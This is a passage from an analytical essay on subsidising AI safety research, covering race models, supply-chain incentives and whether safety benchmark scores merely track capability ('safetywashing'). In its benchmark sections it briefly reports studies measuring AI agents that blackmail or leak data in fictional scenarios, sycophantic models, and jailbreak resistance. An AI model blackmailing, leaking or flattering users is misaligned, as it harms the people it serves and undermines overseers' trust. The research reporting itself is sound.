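Helping the less productive developer catch up makes the contest closer, so the more productive one takes less care. Its chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 78.0% to 76.7%, while the less productive one's rises only from 79.5% to 80.3%. The 2013 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman works the same way when capabilities are public, since the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the less productive developer catch up can help when *θ* is low, because safety then reduces performance only slightly. When *θ* is very high, it is best to give neither developer a moderate subsidy.

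Subsidising the more careful developer, which has more to lose, also backfires in this example. That developer becomes slightly safer, but its rival cuts precautions to keep up. Subsidising the less careful developer gives it a lead and eases the pressure on it to race, while the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

A developer can also count as careful because it believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising this developer is better when its rival thinks safety is much easier. If the rival is only somewhat more optimistic, subsidising the rival can be better. A government would need to know how far apart the two developers' beliefs are, and both would have a reason to sound worried. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them, so exceptions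 may exist.

### Better research and a faster race

Subsidies might also make safety research more productive, for example by paying for shared tools. As under a safety floor, labs then undo part of the gain by racing faster, even if the research has no capability spillover. Gan calculates the effect for three racing labs:

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if labs kept their speed | Research share labs choose | Chance after they respond | Part of the gain lost |
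|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

In the last row, labs put all the compute left after safety work into capability research. Without that limit on compute, they might have undone more of the gain.

The offset makes the subsidy less valuable but still worthwhile. If firms in the numerical race undid 30% of the protection, *m* would fall to 0.056, efficient precaution would be 0.62, and the right subsidy would be about 32. In Gan's model, though, even doubled productivity leaves far more danger than a common rule on research shares would.

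A subsidy's effect on safety also depends on when it is paid. In Gan's compute-allocation model, moving compute from customers to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51% if safety starts with over a third of all compute and gets less later. With the same loss to customers, a constant safety share of 14.8% cuts it only to 57.7%. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger than knowledge gained later, so a subsidy could pay a higher rate at first.

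### Paying the right firm in a supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* compares subsidies with audits and fines when one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider and the firms can each pay for safety training. Accidents cost the firms money, so they pay the provider more for a safer model. In some cases the provider underinvests in safety because it bargains with each firm separately and gets only part of the benefit.

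Each firm adds to the provider's safety work until it reaches the level of safety it wants. Suppose that level is 10 and the provider supplies 4, so the firm adds 6. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 7, the firm adds only 3, and the product is no safer. A subsidy to the firm would work better because it would raise the level the firm aims for. If the provider already does all the safety work, the subsidy should go to the provider instead.

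Required safety levels and larger fines can also raise investment without public spending, but they lower profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid these problems. The state could recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit, so that they share the cost of the provider's safety work.

The model covers accidents such as toxic output or bad advice and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. Its case for subsidies is therefore based on benefits that customers and companies can trade over, whereas the numerical race includes a harm of 250 to people outside the market. The model also assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly.

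### What benchmark scores can measure

To set a subsidy that allows for spillover, a funder needs some way to measure it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, came close by comparing safety scores with general capability across dozens of models. They combined a range of capability benchmarks into a single score, using the pattern that explained most of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of chat models followed that score. A positive correlation means that more capable models scored as safer:

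| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

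For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability, so developers can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which is called "safetywashing". Ren and colleagues note that researchers also have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work in grant applications. A larger subsidy would strengthen that incentive.

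Newer studies also find that the link between safety and capability scores depends on the test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability rankings than to one another, though the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. One widely reported bias test tracked reasoning more closely than other bias tests. A funder that rewarded higher scores on that test might therefore be paying for better reasoning.

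*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied models acting as agents. The models' knowledge scores correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks. The scores' correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across a larger group of 40, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that the relationship changed. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their tendency to act safely.

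None of these correlations measures spillover directly. They compare finished models that differ in many ways, so a high correlation may mean only that greater capability improves the safety score, not that safety research made the models more capable. A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover, because a safety project can produce a useful training method that its safety benchmark doesn't detect.

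### Choosing which research to fund

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a more direct test, in which researchers measure how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general capability, then favour methods that improve safety relative to capability. More cautious researchers can choose methods with almost no effect on capability. Some methods for detecting unusual inputs can pass this test because they improve detection without making a model much more accurate at its usual task.

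The cautious rule can reject the better project. In the numerical race, the efficient amount of safety work with *m* = 0.05 and some spillover raises welfare by 15.1 over no safety work, while the efficient amount of work with *m* = 0.02 and no spillover raises it by 2.4. Some spillover is therefore worth accepting when the protection is large enough. A funder who can't estimate the danger added by spillover may still prefer the cautious rule, because that danger must be subtracted to calculate the *m* of 0.05.

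Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that some safety problems can be studied only with more capable systems. They reply that others will advance capability anyway, and that plenty of useful safety work doesn't require more capable systems. This is a good reason not to subsidise general capability research. It is a weaker reason not to subsidise safety work that needs access to the strongest existing models, because that work can be expensive without making the models stronger.

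Funders should also consider what companies would do without the money. In the race, firms choose 0.25 of the safety work that helps them win even without a subsidy, so paying for every unit partly rewards work they would have done anyway. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which examines where companies are likely to focus, adds that funders should be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good. This harm may not show up in a model's scores. One respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that research on predicting new capabilities could enable dual-use advances that would offset its safety benefits.

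Paying for benchmark scores could also reward a program that can't tell safe behaviour from unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that a program that labelled every record of an agent's behaviour "unsafe" would score 0.690 on one benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results. The program would score only 0.5, no better than guessing, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records.

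A funder could instead have independent evaluators apply a new method to a fixed model, compare it with an untreated copy, and pay only if safety improves by more than a set amount relative to capability. A developer then couldn't earn the subsidy just by training a larger model. The comparison still would not measure the danger from rivals copying the method and speeding up, which is part of why *m* falls from 0.08 to 0.05 in the numerical race.
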